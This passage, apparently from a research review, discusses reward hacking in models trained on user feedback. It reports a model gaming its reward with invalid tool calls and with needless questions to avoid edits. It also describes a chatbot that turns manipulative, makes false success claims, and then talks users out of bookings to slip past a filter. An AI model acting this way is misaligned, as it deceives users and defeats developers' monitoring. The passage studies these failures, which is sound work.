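The cycle also produced new kinds of reward hacking. At first, the system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model avoided risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward after monitoring showed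 that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which users notice at once. It is less convincing for a script whose log file fills the disk after six weeks, or for flattery that users enjoy.

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, users rated new answers in every round, so the ratings were never out of date, but the chatbot still became manipulative. New labels correct a reward model that no longer predicts raters' preferences well. If the raters prefer bad answers, new labels only train the policy to match those preferences more accurately.

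Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in standard safety data. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harm only slightly, though it improved the model's results on some safety tests. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.
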